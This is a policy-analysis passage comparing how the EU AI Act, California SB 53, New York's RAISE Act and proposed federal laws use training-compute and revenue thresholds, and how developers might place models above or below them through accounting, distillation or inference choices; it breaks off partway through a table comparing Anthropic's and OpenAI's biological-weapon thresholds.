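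The text of SB 53 in AGORA also makes its obligations "cumulative with any other duties" under other law. A developer therefore cannot defend itself against California's attorney general by showing that it has complied with EU law.

### Three developers under four laws

The three companies below illustrate the effect of the thresholds. Assume that each sells one model in all four places, had the same revenue last year as this year, and has no larger affiliates.

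| | 3 × 10^25 FLOP, $2 billion revenue | 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $2 billion revenue | 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $50 million revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumed systemic risk, full duties | Presumed systemic risk, full duties | Presumed systemic risk, full duties |
| California SB 53 | No duties | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer, lighter duties |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No duties | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer, lighter duties |
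| South Korea, safety duties | None | Apply if the other two conditions are met | Apply if the other two conditions are met |
| What remains if it keeps the model out of the EU | Nothing from these laws | Full state duties, possibly Korean ones | Lighter state duties, possibly Korean ones |

Illinois will classify all three companies as California does.

Only the first company would benefit from being free to choose which law applies to it. Of the four laws, only the European one requires it to examine its model for large-scale dangers, and it could avoid that duty by choosing California's, New York's or Korea's law instead. When the laws apply cumulatively, it has the full European duties unless it persuades the Commission that its model does not belong in the category. Its $2 billion in revenue makes no difference under any of the four laws.

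The choice of compute threshold hardly matters for the second company, because its model is above all of them. Even if the company could choose a single regime, it would still have duties and would only be choosing which ones it preferred, such as California's longer deadline for reporting incidents.

The third company differs from the second only in revenue. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^26 operations costs $70 million, so this company's model would have cost about $140 million in computing, nearly three times its annual revenue. It is probably a young company spending its investors' money. The states give it lighter duties and no fines, while Europe treats the two companies the same. The lowest compute threshold determines whether a company has duties anywhere, but the revenue cutoff determines how heavy this company's duties are in the states.

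### Other ways in which developers are unlike authors

A developer decides how much compute to use, so a company that would rather avoid California's law can plan a training run of 9.5 × 10^25 operations, just below the law's threshold. An honest researcher doesn't have this control over a p-value, which depends on the data, and one who hopes for 0.004 but gets 0.03 can only run another study.

An author with a p-value of 0.03 needs a second journal with a looser standard, but a developer can stay below a threshold by training less, even if every country uses the same one. Harmonising the thresholds would therefore stop developers from choosing between regimes, but they could still choose how much to train. Training less normally produces a weaker model, which discourages developers from doing it. To stay just below a threshold of 10^26 operations, a company that had planned to use 1.1 ×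 10^26 would give up about 9% of the training, while one that had planned to use 10^27 would give up 90%.

Another difference is that an author wants to meet the standard, because an accepted paper is evidence she can show to readers and employers. In Lerner and Tirole's model, some applicants choose a strict certifier for this reason. A developer gets no comparable endorsement from being too small for SB 53, because the law does not certify that a model below 10^26 operations is safe, and a customer who understood the law would know this. A developer that wants to reassure customers can voluntarily publish its test results whether it is above or below the threshold. The market pressure that keeps strict certifiers in business therefore gives a developer little reason to cross a regulatory threshold on purpose.

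### Keeping a model out of a strict market

A developer can avoid the EU's threshold by not selling there, so the comparison with authors choosing a journal holds for any company that can do without the European market. But a developer that leaves the EU loses a market of about 450 million people, whereas most authors lose little by passing over a strict journal when an equally respected one will take the paper.

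A company will stay in a market if the profit it expects there is greater than the extra cost of complying. That extra cost depends on which other laws the company already has to meet. Suppose that meeting the European duties from scratch costs $20 million a year, that half of this work would also satisfy the American states, and that Europe brings in a profit of $15 million a year before those costs. A company with a model at 2 × 10^26 FLOP and enough revenue to count as large must already do the shared half for the American states. Complying in Europe costs it only another $10 million, so it stays. A company with a model at 3 × 10^25 FLOP has no American duties, so it would have to spend the full $20 million to stay in Europe, and it leaves.

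The figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. Leaving Europe is most attractive to developers whose models fall between the two thresholds, because only Europe requires them to do the compliance work. If other jurisdictions lowered their thresholds to 10^25, these developers would gain less by leaving, even if Europe kept its rules the same.

Companies have kept AI products out of the EU. In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, there. It blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". The licence for Llama 3.2, released that September, did not allow companies based in the EU or individuals living there to use the multimodal models, though they could use products that others had built with the models.

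The compute threshold does not explain Meta's decision. Meta built the larger of its two multimodal models on a text model with 70 billion parameters, trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training the text model took roughly 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold. The later training on images would have had to add more than half as much compute again to reach it. In the same summer, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a text model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, without excluding Europe. Axios reported that Meta's difficulty was with data protection law, which restricted its use of Europeans' posts for training.

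Other well-known delays to EU launches also had causes unrelated to compute. Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but did not launch it in the EU until July, after the Irish data protection regulator asked for more information about privacy. Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. European iPhones received them at the end of March 2025, about five months after American ones.

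These cases are good evidence that large companies will withhold or delay a product in Europe when a rule is costly or unclear enough, but they are weak evidence about thresholds. All of them began before the duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, so none could show how a company responds to those duties once they apply. Google and Apple also eventually released their products in Europe. A delay only postpones the European duties, although a developer between the two thresholds does gain some months in which no frontier safety law applies to its model.

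Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a developer can avoid the European duties by clearly excluding the Union from its model's distribution and use. If another company then builds the model into a product that it sells in the Union, that company counts as the model's provider, so the model is still regulated. The second company may find the duties hard to fulfil, since it did not train the model and may not know how it was trained.

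Withholding a model from the market avoids fewer duties in California than in the European Union. The EU's duties depend on placing a model on the market, so a company that never offers its model there is generally exempt from them. SB 53 applies from the start of training, so a large developer in San Francisco that withheld its newest model from all customers would avoid only the transparency report. It would still have to provide the framework and the summaries of risks from internal use.

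### California's option to follow federal rules

One provision of SB 53 lets developers choose which rules to follow. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the act's rules on reporting critical safety incidents. A developer that declares that it intends to use the alternative is then deemed to comply with the act's reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal standard.

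The option covers only federal documents, so a developer cannot use it to substitute European or New York rules. The document must set incident-reporting requirements "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It need not require any report to California, so a developer could report to the federal government alone. The office must withdraw the designation if the document stops meeting these conditions.

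The provision also covers only the section on incident reporting. The duties to publish a framework and transparency reports are in another section, and the whistleblower rules are in the Labor Code. A developer that reported all its incidents under a federal rule would still have to comply with California's other requirements.

A developer that chooses the federal standard and then fails to meet it violates California's law. Suppose the office designated federal guidance with a 72-hour deadline, and a developer that had opted for it reported an incident after five days. The developer would be in violation, even though California's own rule would have allowed 15 days. Choosing the federal standard may still make sense for a company that has to follow the federal rule anyway and wants only one reporting procedure.

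The journal comparison would hold if developers could escape California's definition by choosing an alternative with a higher compute threshold. The statute makes that unlikely. A federal rule with a threshold of 10^27 operations would require no reports from most of the developers that California covers, so the office could hardly call it equivalent. A developer at 2 × 10^26 operations might still follow such a rule voluntarily, but it would then have to report its incidents as the rule prescribes. The option gives developers a say in how they report, but California's own definitions still determine who must report.

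Two other clauses connect the act to federal decisions. When the Department of Technology recommends changes to California's definitions each year, it must align them with any definition in federal law or regulation, so far as that is consistent with the act's purposes. A federal threshold could therefore become California's, but only if the legislature accepted the recommendation, and it would then apply to every developer. The act also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a developer's contract with a federal body. A developer could in principle negotiate terms that displace a particular duty, but a federal agency would have to agree to them, and the rest of the act would still apply.

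### How preemption would change the thresholds

When federal law preempts state law, the state's threshold no longer applies to any developer, whatever the developer would prefer. California's SB 53 similarly preempts any local law adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco cannot add its own threshold.

The effect depends on which kind of preemption Congress chooses. A ceiling forbids states to require more than federal law does, and a floor sets a minimum that states may exceed. Suppose that the federal threshold is 10^26 and a state later lowers its own to 10^25:

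| Federal law | Threshold for a developer selling in that state | Duties for a model at 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| No preemption | 10^25 | State duties |
| Floor | 10^25, if the state law counts as more protective | State duties |
| Ceiling | 10^26 | None under American law |

A federal ceiling above the states' thresholds would leave only the higher threshold, which is the result developers would get if they could choose freely among American regimes. Developers would not have chosen it individually, although they could lobby for it together. The European threshold would remain in all three rows, since Congress cannot displace European law. A developer that sold its model in both the United States and Europe would still have duties above 10^25 operations.

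### Where preemption stands in December 2026

Congress has not enacted a law that overrides the state frontier acts. The main attempts to override state AI laws over the past year have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed statement by a federal agency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

President Trump signed the order, number 14365, on 11 December 2025. In it, he told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous". In its framework of 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme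 would preempt the conflicting parts of a law such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

None of these gives a developer a safe reason to ignore SB 53. The act yields only to the extent that federal law preempts it, and an order telling government lawyers to sue does not preempt a state law. Federal pressure can still lead a state to change its law before a court rules. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a notice-based version in May 2026, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original. The lawsuits may have influenced the legislature, though the timing does not prove it. Colorado's act also had no compute threshold, so its replacement is only weak evidence of how the frontier laws would fare.

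In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which combined federal duties for frontier developers with a three-year limit on state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The limit applied to state laws that specifically regulate the development of a model, but not to laws on its use, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. A temporary limit would change the set of thresholds when it began and again when it expired, unless Congress renewed it.

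The two then introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act. It would use the same compute threshold as the states, more than 10^26 operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). It would cover any company operating in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained, or begun to train, a model above that threshold, so coverage would not depend on the company's connection with a particular state. In return, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. States could keep their general laws, rules on how people use AI, protections for minors and rules for their own procurement.

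The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause covers laws already in force. A developer might argue that SB 53 is now void, and California might answer that its obligations are older than the federal act. The summary supports the developer's argument, because it names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind the clause targets. California's whistleblower protections do not clearly fall within any of the three areas, so they would have a better chance of surviving.

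The bill keeps the compute threshold at 10^26, so it would not at first change which models are covered in the United States, but it would change which companies have the heavier duties. The bill's "large" category requires more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development, measured over 36 months. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and $1.5 billion in spending would be in the lighter category in California and the heavier one under the bill. An official in the Commerce Department could also raise the compute threshold by regulation, and the summary mentions no power to lower it. If the official raised it to 10^27, and the bill had displaced the state laws, a model at 2 × 10^26 would no longer have duties in the United States but would still be far above the European threshold.

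On 19 November 2026 Trahan published a new section-by-section summary of the bill, which now calls for "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would stand, Broadband Breakfast reports. On the same day Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of another bipartisan bill, the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports. Jacobs describes it as "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Its sponsors have not yet published the text.

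If federal law sets a floor, courts would have to decide whether a state law is more protective. Suppose federal law requires audits above 10^26 operations, while a state requires only a short public report but starts at 10^25. The state law covers more models but requires less for each. If courts compare the laws as a whole, they could find either one more protective. If they compare them model by model, the state law would still apply to models between the two thresholds but not to those above 10^26, so the lower threshold would stay in force.

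No preemption law is likely before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026 but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Bills that have not passed when the old Congress ends will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, which makes a strict ceiling less likely. But Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any law would have to survive a veto from a president who wants light regulation. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterms but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard.

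## How far can a developer change its own compute count?

Accounting choices can change a developer's total by tens of percent, which matters only if the developer is already close to a threshold. Changing how the developer builds the model can have a much larger effect. A developer that trains a small model on the output of a large one, or has a finished model use more compute for each answer, may reach the same ability with a tenth of the training compute or less. The laws in Europe, California and New York count only some of the extra compute these methods use.

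### Two ways to estimate the total

An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes the two usual methods of counting training compute. One estimates it from the size of the model and the amount of training data, at about six operations per parameter for each training token. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. If a model uses only part of its network for each token, only the active parameters count.

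Training a model with 4 × 10^11 active parameters on 3.5 × 10^13 tokens takes 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the American threshold of 10^26. If the developer then uses another 20% on post-training, the later stages that teach the model to follow instructions and solve problems, the total rises to 1.008 × 10^26, just above the threshold.

The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U,

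where C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H their peak speed in operations per second, and U the share of that speed they achieve on average. The Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion operations a second for Nvidia's H100 chip. At 40% utilisation, 20,000 of these chips would need about 123 days for the first stage of the example and would again give 8.4 × 10^25. If the developer assumed 50% instead, the same chips and days would give 1.05 × 10^26. A developer that has not measured utilisation carefully could therefore put the same run on either side of the threshold.

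Faster, less precise arithmetic doesn't lower the count, because the Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. The American laws also count integer operations, so switching to whole numbers wouldn't lower the count there either.

Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that there was no standard way to measure training compute, but thought the details were not critical because the largest runs were growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, an error of 30% corresponds to about ten weeks of growth. That matters little for estimating roughly when the industry will cross a threshold, but it matters more for deciding whether one company at 9.5 × 10^25 operations has legal duties.

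### What goes into the total

Under the Commission's general rule, a provider should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. California's SB 53 has a much shorter rule, which New York copied. Both states count the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the scores they receive.

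| Computation | European Commission's guidelines | SB 53 and RAISE |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic training data that stays private | Counts, including discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Earlier training of weights that the developer merges or builds on | Counts | Probably counts |
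| Training the larger model used for distillation | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Training a reward model, which scores the main model's attempts | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments that yield only lessons for the staff | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Does not count | Not mentioned |

The state laws list what the total "shall include" but don't define the limits of a training run, which leaves room for argument. In the example above, suppose that 40% of the post-training compute went into generating synthetic data (text written by an AI model for use in training). A developer that leaves out this compute gets a total of about 9.4 × 10^25 and has no duties. California's attorney general could reply that generating the data was part of the training. The statute doesn't settle the point, though New York's new office could do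 so by regulation.

In Europe, the treatment of synthetic data can determine whether the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Suppose a developer uses a model with 5 × 10^11 active parameters to write 10^13 tokens and keeps the best tenth. At two operations per parameter per token, that takes 10^25 FLOP. The Commission counts all of it, because the developer had to generate the rejected samples to find the good ones. If the training run itself takes 4 × 10^24, the total is 1.4 × 10^25, which is enough for the law to presume systemic risk. If the developer published all the data, it could leave out the compute used to generate it and report 4 × 10^24. The Commission allows this because a provider may be unable to tell public synthetic data from other public text. But publication would also give competitors the data, so few developers are likely to do it just to reduce the count.

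### The European margin of error

A provider in Europe may use any method that it judges accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. If it reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the actual total could therefore be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. If it reports a total at the threshold of 10^25, the actual total could be as high as 1.3 × 10^25.

The guidelines give a developer some choice. If one reasonable method gives 9.5 × 10^24 and another gives 1.1 × 10^25, the developer does not have to use the higher figure, but it must document its method, assumptions and uncertainties. A developer that knows its total is 1.2 × 10^25 still can't treat the model as below the Act's threshold, because the margin of error only allows for imprecise measurement.

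The provider should make its estimate before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25, it must notify the Commission within two weeks. If it is below, the provider must keep tracking the total for as long as it develops the model, including after release. Later training by the same provider counts toward the same model's total, so renaming a new version does not restart the count. California and New York have no comparable error margin or estimation procedure. But their definitions include a run that is meant to exceed 10^26, so a company cannot wait until the run ends to find out whether the law applies.

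### When one company modifies another's model

The Commission regards a company that modifies another developer's model as the provider of the modified model if the modification took more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, so a company that adds 8 × 10^24 FLOP does not normally become a provider. A company that adds 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP does, and it must notify the Commission because the original model was already in the systemic risk category.

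If the company doesn't know the original total and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. In the example, keeping the total secret would cut the amount the developer's customers can safely add from 10^25 to 3.3 × 10^24.

The one-third rule also leaves a gap just above the European threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and an unrelated company adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP, and the law would have presumed systemic risk if the first company had done all the training. But the first company's own model is below the threshold, and the second company is not presumed to be a provider because it added less than a third of the original compute. The first company can't avoid the presumption by hiring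 a contractor to do the extra training, because the Commission attributes work done on a provider's behalf to the provider. The one-third figure is also only indicative, so the second company could still count as a provider if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or risk.

American law has no one-third rule. If a company adds 2 × 10^25 operations to a model that another company trained with 9 × 10^25, the definition of a frontier model seems to include both amounts. But a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet that definition, and this company used only 2 × 10^25 itself. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether New York's act covers them.

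### Further training and enlarged models

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines ways to make a model more capable without a matching rise in its legal compute count. Its analysis of US law covers Executive Order 14110, which was then still in force. The order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted toward the threshold. A developer could have trained a model with just under 10^26 operations, added a second large training run, called it fine-tuning, and argued that neither run exceeded the threshold.

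They proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They wanted to catch disguised retraining without making regulators track every small adaptation, and noted that the model-sharing site Hugging Face already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. The 15% figure comes from a scaling law in which loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.15. They took a 2% fall in loss as the smallest improvement they could reliably distinguish from noise, which requires

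0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144,

or 14.4% more compute, and they rounded this up.

SB 53 and RAISE close the gap more simply by counting all of a developer's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the EU also counts both. Full counting is the better rule for a developer's own models, because the 15% figure measures general prediction error and a small amount of well-chosen training can improve particular skills much more. Pistillo and Villalobos cite one method that greatly improved performance on practical tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) similarly argues that training models to reason at length can bring a significant gain with very little extra compute. Counting this training in full makes the total accurate, but the training adds so little compute that the model may stay well below the threshold.

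In model expansion, a developer adds untrained parameters to a finished model and trains the enlarged version, which learns faster than a new model of the same size because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos report savings of 20% to 76%. The European count includes the earlier training, and the state laws' phrase "other material modifications" probably covers the enlargement, so a developer can't avoid a threshold by splitting the work into two stages that are each below it.

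Enlarging a model can also reduce the compute actually needed. If an enlarged model takes 6 × 10^25 operations in total and performs like an ordinary one trained with 1.2 × 10^26, it is below the American threshold even when every operation is counted. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^25 in the United States and 5 × 10^24 in Europe, or to 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^24 to allow for the largest savings. Neither the EU nor the US states have adopted such adjustments.

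### Distillation

A distilled model, or "student", benefits from the training of a larger "teacher" without repeating it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability by up to a factor of ten.

Some of their evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. They cite Orca, a student of ChatGPT and GPT-4 that used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute, and TinyBERT, which was 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, but a smaller student is not necessarily as capable as its teacher. Their plot comparing language models at equal performance shows a saving of 60%, or a factor of two and a half. They also report roughly tenfold savings at equal performance when a new reinforcement learning agent learns from older ones.

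In the most worrying case, a company would train a teacher model with 2 × 10^26 operations, keep it internal, and sell a student model trained with 8 × 10^24. In California the company would still be a frontier developer, because SB 53 covers unreleased models. If its revenue were high enough to make it a large frontier developer, its safety framework would have to cover the teacher. But the student would not be a frontier model, so the company could release it without a transparency report.

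European law is less clear. The Commission excludes the teacher's training compute from the student's count. That leaves 8 × 10^24 plus the compute used to generate private training data, which could stay below the threshold. But the Commission's guidelines also list distillation among the techniques that make models hard to separate, and say that a provider's later development work belongs to the same model as the original training run. On that reading, the student would share the teacher's classification. The Commission might also argue that the company has placed the teacher on the market, because its examples of doing so include using a model in internal processes essential to a product. It has not said whether generating training data for a product qualifies.

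New York originally addressed this problem with a distillation clause. The clause treated a student model as a frontier model if its teacher was one and the student's compute cost more than $5 million, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, it would have covered students trained with about 7 × 10^24 FLOP or more. The March 2026 amendments removed the clause, and the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), contains no replacement in its definition of a frontier model.

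Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two remedies. The first, which the deleted clause resembled, is to regulate every student whose teacher exceeded the threshold. The second is to lower the threshold tenfold for reused models, to 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in Europe. The teacher rule is better targeted, because it doesn't assume that every act of reuse saves the same amount of compute. But it depends on regulators finding out about teachers that a company never releases, and it misses a student that outperforms its teacher if the teacher was just below the threshold. The tenfold rule catches that student, along with many models that gained little from reuse. Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 40 organisations with models above 10^24 at the end of 2024, but they also warned that cheap techniques, like those a team of six used to build Orca, could increase the number.

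### More compute for each answer

Inference is the use of a trained model to produce answers. A developer can improve those answers without changing the training total by letting the model reason for longer, or by generating many attempts and selecting the best. In one set of mathematics results that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, generating ten times as many attempts helped about as much as using five times the training compute.

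They estimate more broadly that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute on each request can replace about a 100-fold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP could then perform like one trained with 10^26. For most tasks the benefit levels off after that, but in mathematics and coding it continues further. They would add the training equivalent of the extra inference to the legal count, which would put this model well above the European threshold. Neither the Commission's guidelines nor the state laws do this. Both count some inference that helps train a model, such as generating private training data under the European guidelines, but not inference used to answer customers.

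Pistillo and Villalobos doubted that developers would use this method widely to avoid the law, because it makes every answer more expensive. That reasoning still holds for a company with millions of users, which is unlikely to multiply its costs a thousandfold just to avoid some reports. But the expense offers less protection against catastrophic misuse, because someone planning a cyberattack may need only a few very good answers and could afford to pay heavily for each.

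Later work has strengthened the technical concern. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) argues that a model's ability increasingly comes from how people deploy it, including software that gives it tools and memory and lets it act in repeated steps. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* recommends including inference in measures of performance, and cites a report that inference used about four times as much compute as training. Total inference also rises when more people ask easy questions, so that ratio doesn't measure capability or the compute behind a single answer, which is the subject of Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal.

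A threshold for inference would be harder to apply than one for training. The developer may not control how much compute a customer uses, and anyone who downloads an open model can run it thousands of times on the same problem. Ansari assesses twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and finds that commercial providers already have the basic technology for fifteen. However, Ansari assumes here that the company running the model cooperates and that users have limited skill, and rates none of the twenty as adequate against a state-level operator. Ansari concludes that training thresholds are still useful as an initial screen but cannot govern what happens after training.

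### Efficiency and evasion

A developer may use any of these methods for ordinary commercial reasons. Distillation makes a model cheaper to run, and reusing old weights saves electricity. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A low total is therefore poor evidence that a company was trying to avoid the law.

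A developer can lower its compute count by doing less computation or by moving some of it out of the count, and the two call for different responses from a regulator. Suppose that a new algorithm produces the same model with 8 × 10^25 operations instead of 1.2 × 10^26. The developer has done a third less computation and the count is accurate, so a regulator that still wants to cover the model has to lower the threshold or assess the model's abilities directly. Suppose instead that the developer still uses 1.2 × 10^26 operations but records 4 × 10^25 of them as the work of a nominally separate company. The regulator can correct that count by defining the total more carefully.

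Distillation from a private teacher falls between these cases. The student takes less compute to train, but only because the company used a lot of compute on the teacher. If the company made twenty small models from the same teacher, adding all of the teacher's compute to each one would be excessive, since every model would appear to have taken more than 10^26 operations. New York's deleted clause avoided this problem because it depended on whether the teacher was above the threshold and didn't add the teacher's compute to the student's.

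### Measuring revenue

A developer can't get under the $500 million revenue cutoff in California and New York by moving its AI work into a subsidiary, because the revenue of affiliates counts too, whatever its source. A laboratory that earns $20 million is over the cutoff if its parent earns $600 million from selling furniture.

A start-up with $40 million in revenue does not become large merely because a company with $200 billion in revenue owns 30% of it. It may become large if the investor can also direct the start-up's decisions. Neither definition of an affiliate gives a percentage of shares at which control begins, so contracts and voting rights could matter as much as the size of the investment.

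Because the test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, a company that earned $100 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would remain in the lighter category until January 2028. A new independent company has no revenue to count, even if investors have given it $2 billion. The delay also applies when revenue falls. A company that earned $510 million in 2027 and $490 million in 2028 would still count as large until January 2029.

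A company near the cutoff might try to postpone a contract from December to January, or arrange for a cloud platform to record the customer's full payment and pass on only part of it. If customers pay $600 million and the platform keeps 20%, the developer could record $480 million. The laws refer to gross revenue, so a regulator could challenge an arrangement that hides the developer's own sales. But under a genuine resale agreement, the developer's revenue may be only the smaller amount. These tactics can help a company with $520 million in revenue get below the cutoff, but they would do little for one with $5 billion.

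### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check a compute total when the developer publishes the number of parameters and training tokens. Otherwise, they have to guess both. If each guess could be too high or too low by a factor of two, the true total for a model estimated at 5 × 10^25 FLOP could be anywhere from 1.25 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. That whole range is above the European threshold, but it doesn't show whether the model is above the thresholds in California and New York. Data on chips and electricity can narrow the range if outsiders know how much of a data centre's time went into that model.

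Revenue is easier to check for a listed company, which publishes audited accounts, than for a private start-up, which may publish nothing. Gluck explains that the disclosure statements New York requires must list anyone who owns at least 5% of a privately held developer. This could help the state check which companies are affiliates. But a developer that considers itself too small for the large category does not file a statement, so the state lacks this information about the companies whose status is most doubtful.

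The European Commission is better placed than the public to check a developer's compute count. The provider of a model above the threshold must send the Commission an estimate of the compute to two significant figures and describe the method. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can classify the model itself and impose a fine. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when those powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026), so it will have to choose which estimates to examine closely.

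A provider that estimates its model's training compute at 9 × 10^24 FLOP doesn't have to notify the Commission. The Commission can ask for the technical documentation, which must describe the training process, but providers of qualifying open-source models that are not classed as posing systemic risk don't have to prepare it. Outsiders can count an open model's parameters, but to estimate its training compute they also need the number of training tokens, which they can't get from the published weights.

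In California, an employee could expose a false compute count. SB 53 protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that a frontier developer has violated the act. But according to Gluck, the protection covers staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules the chips may know the true count without having that responsibility.

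## What happens when companies set their own capability thresholds?

Legislators set the compute thresholds, but companies set the capability thresholds, which determine when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. California requires large frontier developers to define such thresholds, and the EU's Code of Practice asks for something similar. A developer can therefore write its own standard and revise it later, instead of only choosing among standards set by others.

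### What the laws require companies to write

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, which makes previously voluntary promises legally binding. But the law sets no minimum for what those frameworks must promise. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis for California's legislators, that the bill prescribes no standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company could therefore comply by setting a threshold that hardly any model would reach and then following it.

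The limits on revising a framework are procedural. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but nobody outside the company has to approve the change. A company could raise a threshold on 1 March, release a model that exceeded the old threshold on 2 March, and justify the change on 30 March. It would still have to publish a summary of its risk assessment when it released the model, and it could not make materially false statements about its compliance.

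Earlier drafts were stricter. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed requiring developers to disclose when a model exceeded one of their thresholds and, from 2030, to have outside auditors check every year whether they had followed their own protocols. By September the legislature had dropped the audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

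The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice also lets companies define their own risk tiers, but it constrains them more. Companies that sign it must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. Companies may use other criteria for risks that tiers don't suit. They must also explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable.

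OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to meet both sets of requirements. The framework gives an idea of how much discretion companies have. It sets three tiers each for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory".

The EU's AI Act also requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, whatever tiers they have chosen, so the Commission can object that a company's tiers are too lax. California's law has no such requirement, so its attorney general can mostly enforce only what the company wrote.

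### The thresholds for biological weapons

The companies' own safety policies are older and more detailed than these laws. The table compares the biological and chemical thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, with those in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | The model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | "High": the model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats |
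| What follows | Anthropic maintains its existing protections, including filters on questions and answers, controls on trusted users' access, and security for the model's parameters | OpenAI needs strong security controls, and safeguards against misuse before outside release |
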